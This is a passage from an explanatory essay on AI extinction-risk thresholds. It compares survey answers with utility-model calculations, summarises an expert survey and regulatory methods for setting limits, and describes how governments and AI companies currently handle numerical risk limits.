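Critics of surveys usually object that the answers shift with the wording and may barely differ between one very small probability and another. A government or company that wanted a particular number could probably find a question that produced it. Researchers can guard against this by trying several reasonable wordings and reporting the full range of medians. Even if people refuse at the same rate whatever the risk, the survey still shows widespread opposition to the gamble, which an elected government has reason to care about.

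### The case for calculating

Answers calculated from a utility model can't contradict each other the way a respondent's can, and it's much easier to see which assumptions produce them. Anyone can change the value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model to Jones's figure and see the acceptable risk rise from 0.28% to about 16%. If a survey produces a median of 0.28%, there is no similar way to find out why.

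The model's other advantage is that some of its evidence comes from choices with real stakes. The VSL estimates are based on the dangerous jobs workers took and the cars drivers bought. But much of the evidence on γ comes from hypothetical gambles over income.

However, the result depends on a handful of parameters chosen by economists. Moving γ from 3 to 1.5 raises the cutoff for 10% growth from 1.9% to 10%. Publishing these choices helps, but doesn't make them legitimate. γ and v describe how people value money and safety, which economists have real expertise in measuring. But the weight on future generations is a moral choice, over which economists have no special authority. A government could ask the public what that weight should be, then use the model to calculate the result.

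A harder objection is that accepting small private risks doesn't mean consenting to a collective one. A worker who takes an extra $400 a year for a one-in-25,000 risk of death has agreed to the job, receives the money and can quit. People can't opt out of the risk from AI, and the promised growth might go to others. The model's defenders can reply that it uses wages only to measure how much people value their lives, which doesn't depend on consent. That seems right, but it means the calculation only estimates whether people would gain on average, and their consent would have to be established separately.

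Freese (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Threshold Problem*. Somebody has to decide who benefits, who bears the damage and whose judgement counts, and Freese considers those decisions political even when they draw on extensive quantitative analysis. Jones's model can help with the first two. For example, it shows that people who get none of the extra growth should accept no risk. But it can't determine whether those who benefit may impose the risk on them.

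Some fairness rules also have odd results. If every income group had to gain from the bargain, the rich would in effect make the decision, because they have the most to lose and benefit least from more money. With γ = 2, the cutoff for somebody who consumes ten times the average is only about 0.5%.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it handles hard-to-quantify harms badly. Uncertainty is less of a problem for δ*, because calculating it doesn't require a forecast of the actual risk. The difficulty of quantifying harms is more serious, because wages don't show how much people want humanity to outlive them.

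### What AI policy experts prefer

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and the University of Oxford asked experts how to set limits on AI risk. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 responded. The sample came largely from the OECD's network of AI policy specialists, along with other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

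On average, respondents mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). About 130 people rated each statement, so the differences between these three scores are too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents were neutral on revealed preferences (−0.02), and the gap between that score and the other three is far too large to be chance.

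This counts somewhat against Jones's model, a cost-benefit analysis that gets its value of life largely from revealed preferences. But the statement about revealed preferences described reviewing the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, which is closer to Starr's method than to Jones's. The experts might have rated a calibrated model differently.

None of the 98 statements proposed basing a threshold on the risk that the public says it would accept. The closest statement, that thresholds should be set with input from the public, scored 0.66, the lowest score for any source of input. Input from academic and research institutions scored 1.43, from AI companies 1.12, and from the people most affected by the risks 1.04. For extinction, the people most affected are the public, so it's unclear whether 0.66 or 1.04 applies.

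Some participants worried that the public knows too little about AI to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask people how likely extinction is, but they do not need to know how AI works to say how much risk they would take for a stated benefit.

The experts' support for copying other industries' thresholds was also qualified, since they agreed (0.82) that those thresholds might not suit AI. Nor do other industries share a single standard. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

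Limits on the risk to any one person vary less, and many regulators use one in a million a year. Over 75 years, that comes to 0.0075%, and Jones's 4.9% is about 650 times as high. This doesn't show that the 4.9% is wrong, because a break-even point should be far above the limit a regulator sets for a mature industry. According to the forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, most safety standards set their limits so low that failures basically never happen. Airlines and power stations can meet such limits at a reasonable cost, and people would presumably still fly if flying were ten times as dangerous.

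### How Koessler and colleagues would set a limit

Koessler and colleagues would first decide which kinds of harm the limit covers, over what period and in which places. A narrower scope requires a stricter limit. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, roughly the sum of the three earlier limits.

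A figure like δ* covers society's whole move to advanced AI, so the risk it allows has to be shared across every year and every release. Spread evenly over ten years, a cutoff of 4.9% allows a risk of about 0.5% a year. If companies together release ten dangerous models a year, each release can add only about 0.05%. If every release were allowed the full 4.9%, and the risks were independent, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving all 100 releases.

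Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to set the acceptable level of risk: revealed preferences, copying other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Most regulators seem to have copied one another, but shipping regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenues, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need a cost-benefit analysis too, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits, since it misses much of the value of scientific advances.

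Analysts must then decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Many industries handle the cost of safety with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The risk cutoff could serve only as the upper limit.

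Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty, with a larger one for irreversible harm. In Jones's formula, uncertainty about the risk makes no difference by itself, since an even chance of a 1% or 5% risk counts the same as a 3% risk. A margin still makes sense if the estimates are likely to be too low, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed strongly (1.44) that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold.

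Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. It would mainly help set capability thresholds, which name the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A company might also have to notify its board or a regulator if the estimated risk exceeded the threshold. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold, because the danger falls mostly on people outside the company. In the meantime, they encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds.

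### Whether anyone has adopted a number

As of December 2026, no government or leading AI company appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of extinction from AI. By contrast, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has companies apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. But as Ziosi and colleagues explain, it lets them express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers.

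Company policies are even vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from other high-risk industries. All 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Anthropic's policy, for example, set a qualitative boundary and described the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published policy, and a numerical limit would make violations easier to prove.

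In practice, companies use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, states that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation triggers stronger safeguards but doesn't involve estimating the probability of harm.

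The most specific figure so far is for severity. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a law under which the government could block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or if property damage could reach $1 billion. The trigger, as reported, has no minimum probability. This matters because a one in 160 million chance of extinction already amounts to 50 expected deaths.

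Other proposals do not yet set a level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy plan, would give federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels, including for loss of control, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. OpenAI has called for shared limits on how capable new systems may become, but its proposal leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

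### How to report a figure

Until somebody adopts an official number, figures for acceptable extinction risk will come from papers and polls, and readers will have to judge each one separately. Anyone who publishes a figure should first describe the trade-off, including what AI provides, what happens without it and whether waiting is an option. They should also specify the time span and the population, which matter just as much. A limit of 1% could apply to one decision, one year or one model, and "society" could mean people alive today or everyone who might ever live.

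A modelled figure should be presented as a grid. The grid below covers a one-time choice between 2% growth without AI and 10% growth with it, assuming AI doesn't change lifespans. The main figures use a v of 6, and the brackets show the range as v goes from 12 down to 3. A lower r gives later generations more weight.

| r | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% (24–50%) | 10% (5.7–17%) | 4.9% (2.6–8.7%) | 1.9% (1.0–3.5%) |
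| 1% | 50% (36–62%) | 8.7% (4.9–14%) | 3.5% (1.9–6.2%) | 1.2% (0.6–2.2%) |
| 0.5% | 62% (50–70%) | 6.2% (3.5–10%) | 2.2% (1.2–3.9%) | 0.7% (0.3–1.2%) |

The grid is most useful for testing a particular risk. With v at 6, a 1% risk is acceptable everywhere except in the bottom right corner, so people who disagree about γ and discounting can mostly agree to take it if the alternative is no AI. A 5% risk is acceptable only if γ is 1.5 or less. Averaging or counting the cells as if they were equally likely would be a mistake, because adding another column for log-like utility would change the answer.

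A survey report should give the exact question wording and the share of people who accepted the bargain at each level of risk tested. It should also include how many people refused any risk at all, how many contradicted themselves, and whether fewer people refused when the risk was lower. SARA's 1% question measures acceptance at only one level of risk.

Finally, the report should name the value judgements the result depends on and show how it changes without them. For a patient planner and an AI that halves mortality, the cutoff with γ = 2 is 46% if longer lives lead to a larger population, and 0.5% if the population stays the same. Data can't settle whether those extra people should count, and a reader who sees only the 46% won't know that it depends on that judgement.

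A short version for Jones's bargain might read: "In a single choice between no AI and AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, counting only people now alive, the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 10% if γ is 1.5, 5% if γ is 2 and 2% if γ is 3. If AI also halved mortality, the limit for γ of 2 would rise to about 29%. These figures assume that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and that gains for some people can make up for risks to others."
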